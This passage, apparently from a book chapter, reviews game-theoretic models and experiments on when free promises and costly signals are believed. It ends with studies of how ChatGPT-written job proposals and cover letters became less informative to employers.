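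Robson concluded that a population can reach the better outcome of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma only temporarily. In the stag hunt, however, the improvement can last. Mutants who signal and hunt stag only with one another can invade a population of rabbit hunters, because they get 9 together and 7 with everyone else. Once they are common, a mimic who signals but hunts rabbits gets 8 when he could have gotten 9 by hunting stag with the same partner, so rare mimics die out. This partly answers Aumann by showing how hunters could come to rely on a free signal that nobody had a prior reason to believe. Robson also argued that if the same players meet repeatedly in a prisoner's dilemma, the handshake seems to make cooperation inevitable in the long run.

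### Unused signals, errors and records

The handshake needs a signal that the existing population ignores. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) describes this condition as one in which the incumbents "either do not see or do not benefit from" the mutants' message. If slackers already use every available gesture at random, cooperators cannot recognise one another. Having more signals helps because cooperators can switch to a new one after mimics have copied the old one.

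*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) examines a population in which signals are costly and new ones keep arising. Cooperation becomes nearly universal in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it survives without ever taking over, and exploiters continue to take advantage of cooperators. Cooperation does best when new signals arise at a moderate rate and the rules for responding to them change slowly, because the population can then discover profitable signals without losing useful responses. Very strong selection helps the exploiters.

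Errors make it harder for a handshake to start. Suppose handshakers are equally likely to miss the gesture when someone makes it and to see it when nobody does. In Susan and Roberto's game, a handshaker who mistakes a slacker for a friend loses 1. Friends are rare at first, so a group that makes up 1% of the population gains from its handshake only if its error rate stays below a limit slightly under 1%. Small losses from sending or reading the signal have a similar effect, since members of a tiny group take those losses in every meeting but seldom get the benefit.

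People may also know something about each other's past. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, studied strangers who play a prisoner's dilemma after each has seen a few of the other's earlier actions. A small fraction of the population acts from fixed habits, whatever the payoffs. The result depends on whether people are more tempted to cheat a cooperator or a cheat:

- If the temptation is greater against a cooperator, records do not support cooperation. Anyone willing to cooperate with a partner whose record is clean would be even more willing to cooperate with one whose record is bad, so a bad record does its owner no harm.
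- If the temptation is greater against a cheat, cooperation can last as long as people see at least two past actions. They cooperate with partners who have a clean record, cheat those with two or more offences, and sometimes cheat those with one.

Universal cheating is also stable in both cases if people cannot communicate. Heller and Mohlin sketch what happens if people can use a handshake that has a small cost to send and another to read. When cooperators are the more tempting targets, the population keeps moving between cooperation and cheating, much as in Robson's story. When cheats are the more tempting targets, the handshake leads to lasting cooperation. Handshakers invade first. People who send the signal but check their partners' records instead of reading it then replace them, because they save the cost of reading. Finally, people who rely on records and send nothing take over because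 they also save the cost of sending, and the signal disappears.

Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation can last in any prisoner's dilemma if people see only how a partner treated those who cooperated with him. Cheating a cheat then doesn't appear on a person's record. For the homeowner, this means asking how the builder treated customers who kept their side of the bargain, and ignoring his disputes with people who refused to pay.

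### Announcing an intention to neighbours

Two recent models test whether an announced intention to cooperate can survive mimicry when people interact mainly with their neighbours. Both use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets −*r* and the defector gets 1 + *r*, so a higher *r* makes cooperation harder.

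*Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (Song, Shen and Han, 2025) includes four strategies. Unconditional cooperators always announce that they will cooperate, and do so. Conditional cooperators make the same announcement but cooperate only with others who make it. Silent defectors announce nothing and defect. Mimics announce that they will cooperate but defect. Conditional cooperators and mimics also bear a reasoning cost, which represents the mental effort their behaviour is supposed to require.

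When anyone can meet anyone and people strongly favour strategies that pay better, defection wins. Mimics dominate if reasoning is free, and silent defectors dominate if it costs 0.1. The outcome can differ on a grid of 40,000 players who each interact with four neighbours and tend to copy the more successful ones. With *r* at 0.2, Song and colleagues found roughly the following:

| Reasoning cost | Strategies that persist on the grid |
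|---|---|
| 0 | mostly mimics |
| Small, up to 0.14 | conditional cooperators, silent defectors and mimics |
| 0.14 to 0.16 | all four |
| 0.16 to 0.26 | both kinds of cooperator and silent defectors |
| Above 0.27 | mostly silent defectors |

In the middle of this range, the strategies replace one another in a cycle across the grid. Conditional cooperators displace silent defectors because they cooperate among themselves and give the defectors nothing. Unconditional cooperators then displace conditional ones because they avoid the reasoning cost, and silent defectors exploit the unconditional cooperators.

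*Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, a follow-up by Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026), adds the four remaining combinations of announcement and response. With these included, cooperation on the grid stays high up to an *r* of about 0.3, whereas with only the original four strategies it falls quickly above about 0.15. Mimics are fragile but do a lot of damage in some conditions. When *r* is 0.2 and the reasoning cost is about 0.1, they exploit conditional cooperators and hold cooperation down. At a cost of 0.18, they die out and cooperation recovers.

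These results give only limited support to honest talk. Both models subtract a reasoning cost from a mimic's payoff but not from an unconditional cooperator's, even though both send the same message and the mimic also acts the same way in every meeting. This cost works as a small penalty for lying. Without it, mimics win in the four-strategy model on the grid unless *r* is very low.

In the larger model, cooperation can last when reasoning takes very little effort, but not always because announcements become honest. One strategy that helps sustain it is what Song and colleagues call suspicious cooperation, in which people say nothing, cooperate with others who say nothing, and defect against anyone who announces an intention to cooperate. The model also assumes that people never misread a message and have only two messages to choose from. A homeowner who hires a stranger is closer to the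 population in which anyone can meet anyone, and talk fails there in both models.

### False advertising

In what biologists call a *biological market*, animals can choose among possible partners. If they prefer cooperative partners, an individual should benefit from cooperating because it gets chosen. Supporters of this explanation have sometimes claimed that it avoids the problem of cheating. Fraser, in *False Advertising in Biological Markets*, replies that choosers usually need reliable information about candidates, and that researchers have given too little attention to where it comes from.

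Choosers can reward only what they perceive. In the partnership game, an honest candidate gains 2 by looking trustworthy, and a cheat gains 4. A candidate who could behave either way gives up 2 by actually being trustworthy, because he gets 3 from a partnership instead of 5. Competition for partners therefore favours real cooperation only to the extent that cooperation is hard to fake. For example, a builder competing for customers has good reason to photograph a handsome extension for his brochure, but little reason to lay the drains properly if nobody will inspect them.

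The patients in Ghana and Tanzania who looked for a caring manner in their healers gave greedy healers a reason to fake one. More choice would not have helped the patients without better evidence, since a patient choosing among ten healers may find that all ten seem caring.

### When honest talk and babbling are both possible

Even where an honest equilibrium exists, babbling is also an equilibrium, so a sceptic can ask why anyone should expect the honest one. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to ignore what words mean. They rely on the *rich-language assumption* that people who share a language can always make themselves understood, even if they are not always believed.

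The assumption does not always favour honesty. In one of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing and Rayco does not. If she tells Rayco, it hires her for that task, which is worth 2 to her and 5 to Rayco. If she keeps the secret, Rayco's best choice is to hire her as a manager who can decide for herself, which is worth 3 to each of them. An equilibrium in which she tells exists only if Rayco interprets every possible remark as naming one of the tasks. But in English she could say, "I won't tell you before you hire me." Rayco would understand her, and the honest equilibrium would collapse.

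Farrell turned this reasoning into a test of equilibria in 1993. In the test, a speaker departs from an equilibrium by using a new message to say that he is one of certain types. The message is credible if those types would gain from being believed and no other type would. An equilibrium fails the test if someone could send a credible new message.

In the original partnership game, the new message "I am trustworthy" is not credible because a cheat would also gain from sending it, so babbling passes the test. With the building inspector, a cheat would rather keep his limited deal than send the message, so the message is credible and babbling fails the test.

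Farrell's test can overlook mimics who appear only after others have started to speak. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) discusses an example of Farrell's with two types of speaker, here called A and B. The listener chooses the response that suits A, the one that suits B, or a compromise if he cannot tell which type he faces.

| Response | Payoff to type A | Payoff to type B |
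|---|---|---|
| Suited to A | 2 | 1 |
| Suited to B | −1 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0 | 2 |

If nobody reveals anything, the listener compromises. The message "I am type A", if believed, would raise A's payoff from 0 to 2 and lower B's from 2 to 1, so Farrell's test counts it as credible and rejects babbling, even though babbling is the game's only equilibrium. Once every A sends the message, silence identifies a speaker as B and leaves him with 0, so B would rather claim to be A and get 1. The listener then learns nothing from the claim and goes back to the compromise.

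Zeng avoids this mistake by comparing whole equilibria. One equilibrium is more *persuasive* than another if it contains a message sent by at least one type that does strictly better there than in the other. Every other type that sends the message must also either do at least as well or be willing to switch once the better-off types have switched. The criterion selects honest talk when both types gain by revealing themselves, and babbling when both gain by hiding. In the partnership game with the inspector, it selects the honest equilibrium, because trustworthy candidates get 3 there instead of 1 and cheats get 1 either way.

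The criterion has limits. It does not single out the most informative equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model of exaggeration. In some other games, the equilibria form a cycle in which each is more persuasive than the next. Zeng suggests that people may then settle on an equilibrium that reveals nothing, because listeners have reason to doubt any more informative reading of a message.

The criterion also helps determine when a costly signal is worth sending. In Spence's labour market, where workers produce either 1 or 2, an able worker is left with 1.5 after paying for just enough education to stand out. If nobody gets any education, every worker receives 2 − *p*, where *p* is the share of less able workers. Zeng's criterion selects education only when *p* is above one half. A widely used older test, the intuitive criterion, selects it even when *p* is close to zero.

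None of these tests makes free talk effective in the original partnership game. They only select among the equilibria a game already has, and in every equilibrium of that game, messages have no effect on what the chooser does.

### How much mimicry a chooser can tolerate

Compared with the limited deal, trusting an honest candidate gains the chooser 2 and trusting a cheat loses her 4, so she does no worse by trusting everyone who makes the claim as long as there is at most one mimic for every two honest candidates among them. The share of cheats who can lie before this limit is reached depends on how common cheats are.

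| Share of candidates who are trustworthy | Largest share of cheats who can make the claim |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 67% or more | all of them |

Free talk is therefore most likely to fail where the chooser most needs it. She can also tolerate fewer mimics as the stakes rise. If a cheat left her with a payoff of −9 instead of −3, she could tolerate only one mimic for every five honest candidates.

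As more cheats make the same claim as honest candidates, the chooser's average payoff falls steadily until she would do as well by offering everyone the limited deal. Beyond that point she ignores the claim, and each honest candidate's payoff drops at once from 3 to 1. No cheat has a reason to hold back, because in a large market one more liar makes almost no difference to whether choosers listen.

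Something other than the message has to limit the number of successful mimics, such as a dislike of lying, the exclusion of exposed cheats, or a check of past conduct. It need not be very accurate. Suppose that half of the candidates are cheats who have each let down 30% of their earlier customers, and that every candidate claims to be honest. If the homeowner speaks to one former customer of each candidate, chosen at random, 70% of cheats will pass. A candidate who passes then has about a 59% chance of being trustworthy, which is too low for a partnership. If she speaks to two, only 49% of cheats will pass, and the chance rises to just over 67%, which is barely enough. The builder's own assurance doesn't affect this figure, because every candidate gives it.

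## What experiments show about words and costly acts

In practice, some candidates don't say they can be trusted, even when saying so is free and nobody can check it. Experimenters can therefore test whether people who make a promise behave better than people who don't, and whether listeners know which promises to believe. A promise may be a good sign on average even if listeners can't tell sincere promisers from liars.

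### Promises between strangers

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) ran a game much like the homeowner's problem with 230 pairs of people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Player A, the chooser, can stay out, and each player then gets $5. If A goes in, player B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die. The die pays A $12 unless it comes up one, so the roll is worth $10 to A on average. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B took the $14 or rolled a one. Each pair played once. A selfish B would take the $14 whatever he had said, so A should ignore him and stay out.

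In some sessions B could write A a message before A decided, and in others neither player could write. Charness and Dufwenberg then repeated the comparison with a payoff of $7 each if A stayed out, which made trusting B less attractive.

| Payoff to each if A stays out | Could B write? | A went in | B rolled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | No | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 | Yes | 74% | 67% | 50% |
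| $7 | No | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | Yes | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Of the 91 B's who could write, 48 said in some form that they would roll, which Charness and Dufwenberg count as a promise. Of these, 79% rolled, compared with 33% of the others. A's went in 79% of the time when they received a promise and 37% of the time when they did not.

The chance for B to write raised the overall share of B's who rolled by more than 20 percentage points in both versions. That share would not have changed if promises only revealed who was going to roll anyway, so making a promise seems to have led some B's to roll who otherwise would not have. It mattered that B wrote the message. In a further set of sessions where only A could write, B's rolled 39% of the time, no more often than without messages.

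However, the A's did not know which promises to believe. Charness and Dufwenberg's counts imply that the A's trusted 30 of the 38 promisers who rolled and eight of the ten who didn't, which is nearly the same proportion. Ten broken promises are too few to rule out a modest ability to spot liars, and the A's had only a written note to judge by.

If the homeowner dealt with builders like these, a promise would be enough. She would put the chance that a promiser is trustworthy at 0.79, above her threshold of 2/3. A partnership with him would be worth about 1.75 to her, compared with 1 from the limited deal.

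### Guilt and keeping one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt about disappointing people. In their account, a promise makes B more likely to roll because he thinks it has raised A's expectations. Suppose B believes that A expects him to roll with probability τ. A then expects to get $10τ, and B's guilt from leaving A with nothing is 10γτ, where γ measures his sensitivity to guilt. He rolls if this exceeds the $4 he would gain by cheating. If he thinks A puts the probability at 50%, he rolls only if γ is above 0.8. If he has made a promise and thinks it raised A's estimate to 80%, he rolls if γ is above 0.5.

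To test this, they asked the B's afterwards to guess how likely A's had thought they were to roll, and paid $5 for an accurate guess. In all five sets of sessions, B's who had rolled guessed higher than B's who hadn't. When B's could write and staying out paid $5, those who had rolled guessed 73% on average, and those who hadn't guessed 45%. But the B's guessed after choosing, and someone who has just behaved well may assume that others expected it of him.

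Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, tested whether people keep promises because of this kind of guilt or because they value keeping their word. Changes in expectations could not account for the effect of promises, and he concluded that people prefer to keep promises for their own sake. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, found evidence that mostly supports the guilt explanation. They let B's send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and people then behaved much as they had when nobody could send messages. If people cared only about keeping their word, a ready-made promise should have bound them as firmly as one they wrote themselves.

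The difference matters if the homeowner is openly sceptical. A builder who feels bound by his word will keep it even if she doubts him, while one who dislikes disappointing people has less to feel guilty about if he knows she expected little.

On either explanation, breaking a promise hurts the person who breaks it, as in the theories of conscience and lying costs. B's might also have kept their promises because they cared what the experimenter would think of them. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind version of the experiment, designed to remove that concern. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, which suggests that people kept their promises for internal reasons.

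### Promises on television

Television game shows offer evidence from people with far more at stake. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2010), in *Promises and cooperation*, studied a show that ends with a prisoner's dilemma for a large sum. About 40% of the players volunteered a promise to cooperate, and they were 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate than players who volunteered no promise. When the presenter asked players directly what they would do, the promises they made in reply had no relation to what they did.

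Belot and colleagues infer that people do not want to volunteer a lie but may have few qualms about telling one when asked. A player who intends to defect can easily say nothing if nobody has asked him, but refusing to answer the presenter would give him away. The homeowner may therefore learn more from whether the builder makes a promise unprompted than from asking "Can I trust you?" This would stop working if builders found out about it, since a practised liar can easily volunteer a promise.

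The wording of a message also matters. *Malleable Lies*, a study of another high-stakes prisoner's dilemma on television, starts from the idea that people who dislike lying look for statements they can later interpret as true. A contestant might say "I'll share if you will", which is conditional, or "I'm not a greedy person", which only implies that he will share. Contestants who made conditional or implicit statements were less likely to cooperate. So a builder's remark that his firm looks after its customers is probably worth less than a plain statement that he will finish the roof by June.

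Neither study shows that promises caused anyone to cooperate, because the researchers could not keep some contestants silent for comparison. The contestants who volunteered clear promises might have cooperated anyway. This matters less to someone choosing a partner than to a theorist, because the chooser only needs to know who will cooperate.

### How well listeners can tell

Frank's theory of the emotions requires listeners to recognise honest people, not just notice promises. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven measured this ability by asking subjects to estimate the chance that each player on a television show would cooperate, before and after the players talked. The subjects correctly expected more cooperation from women and from players who volunteered a promise. But their estimates were on average only 7 percentage points higher for players who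 cooperated than for players who defected.

This is a small difference given how much a voluntary promise reveals. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2006) report in *A Public Dilemma* that 40% of players cooperated on such a show. If 40% also volunteered promises, and those players were 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate than the rest, then about 70% of promisers and 20% of the others cooperated. An observer who relied only on these two rates would, on average, put the chance of cooperation at 55% for players who cooperated and 30% for those who defected, a gap of 25 points. The subjects seem to have known that promises were a good sign but given them far too little weight.

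Looks alone reveal even less about who will cooperate. In other experiments, people watched clips of strangers playing a prisoner's dilemma, or saw photographs taken at the moment of decision, and mostly did no better than chance at picking out the cooperators.

In *A Public Dilemma*, a contestant's chance of cooperating was unrelated to whether the opponent had promised to cooperate. Contestants may still have believed the promises, since a selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma has no reason to cooperate even if they believe the other player will. The trust game gives better evidence about belief, because A profits from going in only if B rolls.

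### Trust after a broken promise

A chooser learns far more from a broken promise than from the promise itself, but people who have broken one can still use words to regain favour. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), in *Predictable and predictive emotions*, studied 229 pairs at Chapman University in California. In each pair, the trustee first had to fill in how much of $20 he promised to return. The investor then either took $5 or let the trustee have the $20, and a trustee who received it could send back as much as he liked.

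Almost every trustee (95%) promised more than $5, and investors trusted 87% of those who did. Of the 191 trustees they trusted, 81% returned at least what they had promised. Every trustee had to make a promise, so the results don't show how many would have been as generous without one.

The pairs then learned that they would play once more, and that the trustee could first write the investor a message. Trustees who had exploited the investor and broken their promise wrote 19 words on average, while those who had behaved well wrote about six. Trustees who said they felt guiltier were more likely to apologise. Investors were more likely to trust again if they received a message, particularly one with an apology, even after accounting for how far the first payment had fallen short.

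Schniter and Sheremeta argue that emotions such as guilt make these messages reliable, but their data on the 36 promise-breakers give little support to this. The trustees' earlier conduct significantly predicted how well they kept their second promise, while guilt and shame did not. Each dollar of shortfall on the first promise was associated with a shortfall of about 70 cents on the second. With only 36 people, the study could have missed a real effect of guilt, but an investor would have done better to look at the earlier payment than at the apology.

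People are less forgiving when someone has lied to them as well as cheated them. Schweitzer reports in *Promises and Lies* that trust damaged by both untrustworthy actions and deception never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and a run of good behaviour. A promise to change sped up recovery, but less so if the person had lied before. People thus seem to add a penalty for the lie itself, and Lachmann and colleagues think penalties like this keep human language honest.

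### Promises that take effort

If costs make words believable, a promise should carry more weight when it takes trouble to send. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, tested this directly in a working paper. He recruited 204 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. (The number of participants is a little uncertain, because his regressions cover 248 senders.)

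The receiver in Bradley's game starts with 16 tokens. She can split them evenly with the sender or pass them all to him, which increases them to 24. The sender can then share the 24 tokens equally or keep them all. Before she decides, he can send a fixed message promising to share, but he may first have to move sliders on his screen to exact positions. Bradley set the number of sliders at 0, 1, 3, 8 or 20 for different groups, and told everyone what the message required. Twenty sliders took about a minute.

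Among promises that took some effort to send, receivers trusted those that took more effort more often. Each extra slider raised the chance of trust by about 0.6 percentage points, or roughly 12 points between one slider and twenty. When Bradley included promises that took no effort, the trend was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. Senders of promises that took more effort were no more likely to share, and when Bradley asked receivers how many promisers would share, their estimates did not rise with effort either.

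The senders behaved as costly signalling theory predicts when a signal takes everyone the same effort. Moving sliders takes an honest person about as long as a dishonest one, while being trusted raises an honest sender's payoff from 8 tokens to 12 and a cheat's from 8 to 24. A minute's work deterred few people of either kind, since 82% of senders made the promise when it took effort and 91% when it took none.

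The receivers' behaviour is harder to explain. Bradley suggests that they may have wanted to reward the sender's effort without expecting anything in return. He tested this in a second experiment with 103 people, in which a random draw sometimes replaced the sender's decision after he had sent his message. Costlier promises did not increase trust when the draw replaced the decision, which counts against his suggestion. But they did not increase trust when the sender kept control either, and even the usual effect of promises on receivers disappeared. Bradley considers this experiment inconclusive and suspects that its rules confused people.

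The first experiment included so few senders that trustworthiness could have risen by as much as trust did without Bradley detecting it. The experiment therefore does not prove that receivers were wrong to trust promises that took more effort. It is safer to conclude that effort can win trust even without evidence that honest people make more of it, which gives cheats a reason to make the effort too.

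### Helping and punishing

Acts that help or harm someone else may reveal more than effort does, because honest and dishonest people may differ in how willing they are to do them. In an influential 2016 paper, Jordan, Hoffman, Bloom and Rand argued that punishing a wrongdoer on a stranger's behalf is a costly signal of trustworthiness. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani, 2022) cites that paper among earlier evidence that people trust punishers. The same literature suggests that punishment is a weaker sign of good intentions when the punisher could have compensated the victim instead.

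Batistoni and colleagues compared helping and punishing in an online experiment with 2,253 people. Each of 902 candidates had 50 cents and learned that another player might divide money unfairly with a third player. Some candidates could spend up to 45 cents to take the same amount from the unfair player, and the others could spend up to 45 cents to help the victim. A bystander with 30 cents could then send any of it to a candidate. The amount sent tripled, and the candidate decided what share to return.

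Each candidate faced one of three situations. Some knew that the bystander would learn nothing about their earlier decision. Others knew that she would see it but would be paired with a candidate at random. The rest knew that she would see two candidates' decisions and choose one of the candidates.

| | Helping | Punishing |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount spent | 16 cents | 9 cents |
| Candidates who spent nothing | 29% | 58% |
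| Bystanders who chose the bigger spender, where the two differed | 63 of 65 | 36 of 56 |

Candidates spent about 5 cents more when the bystander would see their decision and about 8 cents more when she could also choose between them. The 3-cent difference could be due to chance, so the experiment does not clearly show that candidates compete to look good. Earlier experiments had found such competition in helping. Batistoni and colleagues point out that winners in those experiments were guaranteed new money, while winners in their own experiment received only what the bystander chose to send.

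Candidates who had spent more on either helping or punishing proved more trustworthy, later returning a larger share of the bystander's money. Refusing to help was a worse sign than refusing to punish, perhaps because many cooperative people dislike punishing. On average, candidates returned 33.4% of the tripled amount, just enough to repay what the bystander had sent, so she had to choose a better-than-average candidate to make a profit.

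The size of the cost cannot fully explain why help was a good sign. Bystanders sent 18 cents on average, which became 54, so a candidate could have spent 20 cents on helping to get himself chosen, kept everything he received and made a profit. Some may have done so. But generous people tend to be generous in both parts of the game, and helping is less of a sacrifice for them because they value the result. This fits the version of costly signalling in which types of people differ in how much they value an act. It also resembles Barclay and colleagues' model of help as a sign of concern, though here the help went to a stranger.

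About half of the candidates and bystanders got at least one question about the rules wrong, but the main results about spending held when Batistoni and colleagues excluded people who had misunderstood how spending worked. The researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, but the preference for helpers is too strong to be an accident.

### Preferring a willing partner

A person's choice of partners can show what kind of partner that person would be. In *Signaling Benefits of Partner Choice Decisions*, Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues consider the choice between an able partner, who can provide larger benefits, and a willing one, who is more likely to keep providing benefits.

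In one model, two partners repeatedly decide whether to help each other at a cost to themselves, and each stops helping if the other lets them down. Suppose helping costs 1 per round. An able partner provides 6 per round but stays for four rounds on average, while a willing partner provides 4 and stays for ten.

1. A cooperator nets 5 per round from the able partner, or 20 in total, and 3 per round from the willing partner, or 30 in total. He chooses the willing partner.
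2. A defector takes the benefit once and gets nothing afterwards, so the able partner is worth 6 to him and the willing one 4. He chooses the able partner.

Choosing the willing partner shows that the chooser is a cooperator. Choosing the able partner is less informative, because a cooperator would also make that choice if the able partner stayed longer or provided much more.

Dhaliwal and colleagues tested the idea in nine experiments, seven of them preregistered. People who chose a willing partner over an able one were more generous in an economic game and scored lower on a measure of manipulativeness. Others also preferred them as partners, even those who had chosen an able partner for themselves.

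The signal is most reliable when the person doesn't know that a future partner is watching. In the example, a defector gives up 2 by choosing the willing partner. If that choice made the homeowner trust him, he would gain 4 from her in the partnership game, so he would do better to copy the cooperator. Dhaliwal and colleagues reply that an uncooperative person's good reputation won't last long enough to justify the sacrifice. That is plausible among colleagues or neighbours, but a builder who wants a single advance payment needs a good reputation only until he is paid.

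### Stakes, anonymity and practised liars

Most of these experiments involved a few dollars or less, and people may behave better when honesty costs them little. Game shows suggest that small stakes are not the whole explanation. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (2003) reports that almost half the contestants on the American show *Friend or Foe* cooperated, about as often for more than $10,000 as for $200. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studied contestants on *Golden Balls*, who played for over $20,000 on average. However, television contestants have an audience, unlike a builder talking to a customer in her kitchen.

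Anonymous games played once are a demanding test of conscience because they remove most other reasons to be honest, such as protecting a reputation or hoping for more business. For the same reason, they provide little evidence about the theories in which talk is honest because both sides want a good match, or because a market excludes cheats. In the trust game, nobody could have preferred the limited deal to being trusted, and nobody faced exclusion for cheating.

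Most participants in these experiments also played only once or twice, so mimics had little time to spread in the way that Robson described. But behaviour on *Friend or Foe* changed markedly once contestants could have watched earlier episodes.

Experimenters also take whoever signs up, while markets where customers pay in advance attract people who want to keep the money. A few such people could make a promise worthless. In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, 38 of the 48 people who promised to roll did so. If nine professional cheats had made the same promise, only two thirds of the promisers would have been honest, and the homeowner would have had nothing to gain by believing them.

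## What happened when job applications became free to write

Laboratory games leave open whether messages are informative because they are costly. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 began a much larger test among employers. A well-written job application used to take time and some skill, but a language model can now produce one in seconds. Costly signalling theory predicts that employers now learn less from applications. If applications were informative for another reason, such as that employers and applicants both want a good match, the drop in effort should matter less.

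### Tailored applications on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. Their sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications. In April 2023 the website gave some paying members a tool that writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. The researchers could see who used the tool, but employers could not.

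To measure how well each proposal fitted its job, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score it 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the writer had read the post closely and understood the goal of the task, and four were about general quality, such as grammar and evidence of relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, and a worker who had sent almost the same text to another employer got zero on them. The total ran from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

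Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (about three points) improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, a large amount when the average winning bid was $113. Employers would pay more for tailoring in particular, while general writing quality had no detectable value to them. Galdin and Silbert compared jobs from this period with jobs posted after 26 March 2024, when the market had had time to adjust.

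| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of proposals | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of a one-standard-deviation higher score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star job for each point scored, among hired workers | 1.7 percentage points | none detectable |

By the paper's own estimates, the value employers placed on tailored proposals fell by about 42%, although the abstract gives the impression that employers stopped paying for them altogether. The timing suggests that language models were responsible. Until ChatGPT's release, applicants whose proposals scored three points higher were 30–40% more likely to be hired. This advantage then began to shrink, and it fell to about 10% after the website introduced its own tool.

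Galdin and Silbert also measured effort, as the time a worker took between opening a job post and submitting a proposal. Before ChatGPT, the same worker scored higher on proposals she spent longer on, so the pattern does not just reflect a difference between careful and careless people. Hired workers who had spent longer on their proposals were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. After Galdin and Silbert accounted for effort and corrected for differences in writing speed, a proposal's score did not help predict how the job would go. Employers seem to have valued tailoring because it showed effort, and effort was associated with good work.

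The website's tool broke the first of these links. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, and those that workers spent longer on scored lower. Effort still predicted good work, but employers could no longer infer effort from the text.

This is good evidence for Spence's view that a signal depends on a difference in costs, even though workers spent less than a minute and a half on the average proposal. In Bradley's experiment, a minute of moving sliders did not noticeably separate honest senders from dishonest ones, but moving sliders takes everyone about the same effort. Each job post also drew 29 applications on average, so a freelancer has to write many proposals to get one job, and even small differences in effort add up.

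This is still a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. Applications per job rose to an average of 63, and language models may have changed the jobs employers posted and how workers did them. The figures on five-star jobs also cover only people employers hired, just 1,659 of them in the later period.

### A simulated market without the signal

Everything so far comes from the website's records. To estimate who gains and who loses when proposals stop being informative, Galdin and Silbert needed a model, because nobody observes the ability of workers who don't get hired. They assumed that more able workers find effort easier, and inferred each worker's ability and cost of doing the job from the price she asked and the time she spent applying. They used only data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with no written proposals.

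| Outcome | Simulated change |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | 19% less often |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | 14% more often |
| Average winning bid | 5% lower |
| Workers' total gain from the market | 4% lower |
| Employers' total gain | less than 1% higher |
| Combined gain | 1% lower |

Without proposals, workers compete mainly on price. Abler workers tend to have a somewhat higher cost of taking a job, perhaps because they have better alternatives, so they find it harder to cut their prices. Employers also can't easily identify them from their profiles, because country, reputation and speed of application account for only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability. Workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost lose the most, with employers hiring them 24% less often.

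Employers lose almost nothing because they pay less for the weaker workers they hire. But in the partnership game, the chooser's average payoff falls from 2 to 1 when a separating signal disappears. A lower price may make up for a programmer's lower ability, but it does little for a homeowner whose builder has kept the money.

The simulation probably overstates what has happened so far, because it removes the signal completely, while real employers still pay something for tailored proposals. It also holds the rest of the market fixed and treats anyone who readily spends time on applications as able, although some of them may just have had more time.

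### Judging expertise with and without ChatGPT

For *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026), Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright ran an experiment in which they knew who the real experts were. In 2023 they asked 343 people to write pitches for either a job or a new business. Each person wrote about one field in which they had experience and one in which they had none, first unaided and then with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing in these fields read eight pitches each. These readers knew which pitches involved ChatGPT, and estimated the chance that the writer had experience in the field.

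Cowgill and colleagues report that ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4–9%. The 4% figure measures the evaluators' uncertainty, and the 9% figure is the proportional change in their squared errors. The average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be due to chance.

These figures also show that the evaluators learned little from the unaided pitches, so ChatGPT could not have reduced their accuracy much. Half of the pitches came from people with experience, so an evaluator who answered "50%" every time would have had an average squared error of 0.25. The evaluators did worse than this even on pitches written without ChatGPT. Across the whole experiment, they gave experienced writers about a 47% chance of having experience and inexperienced writers about 43%. They could tell the two groups apart slightly, but they were far too confident about individual pitches.

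ChatGPT made the pitches slightly better on average and more alike, and the variance of the evaluators' ratings fell by about 9%. But evaluators gave writers a 45% chance of having experience, on average, whether or not ChatGPT had helped, so they did not mistake better writing for expertise.

### Cover letters and unsuspecting readers

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments with cover letters. Language models improved the letters, most of all for weaker applicants. But applicants did not get more interviews, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. The paper concludes that language models make letters less informative.

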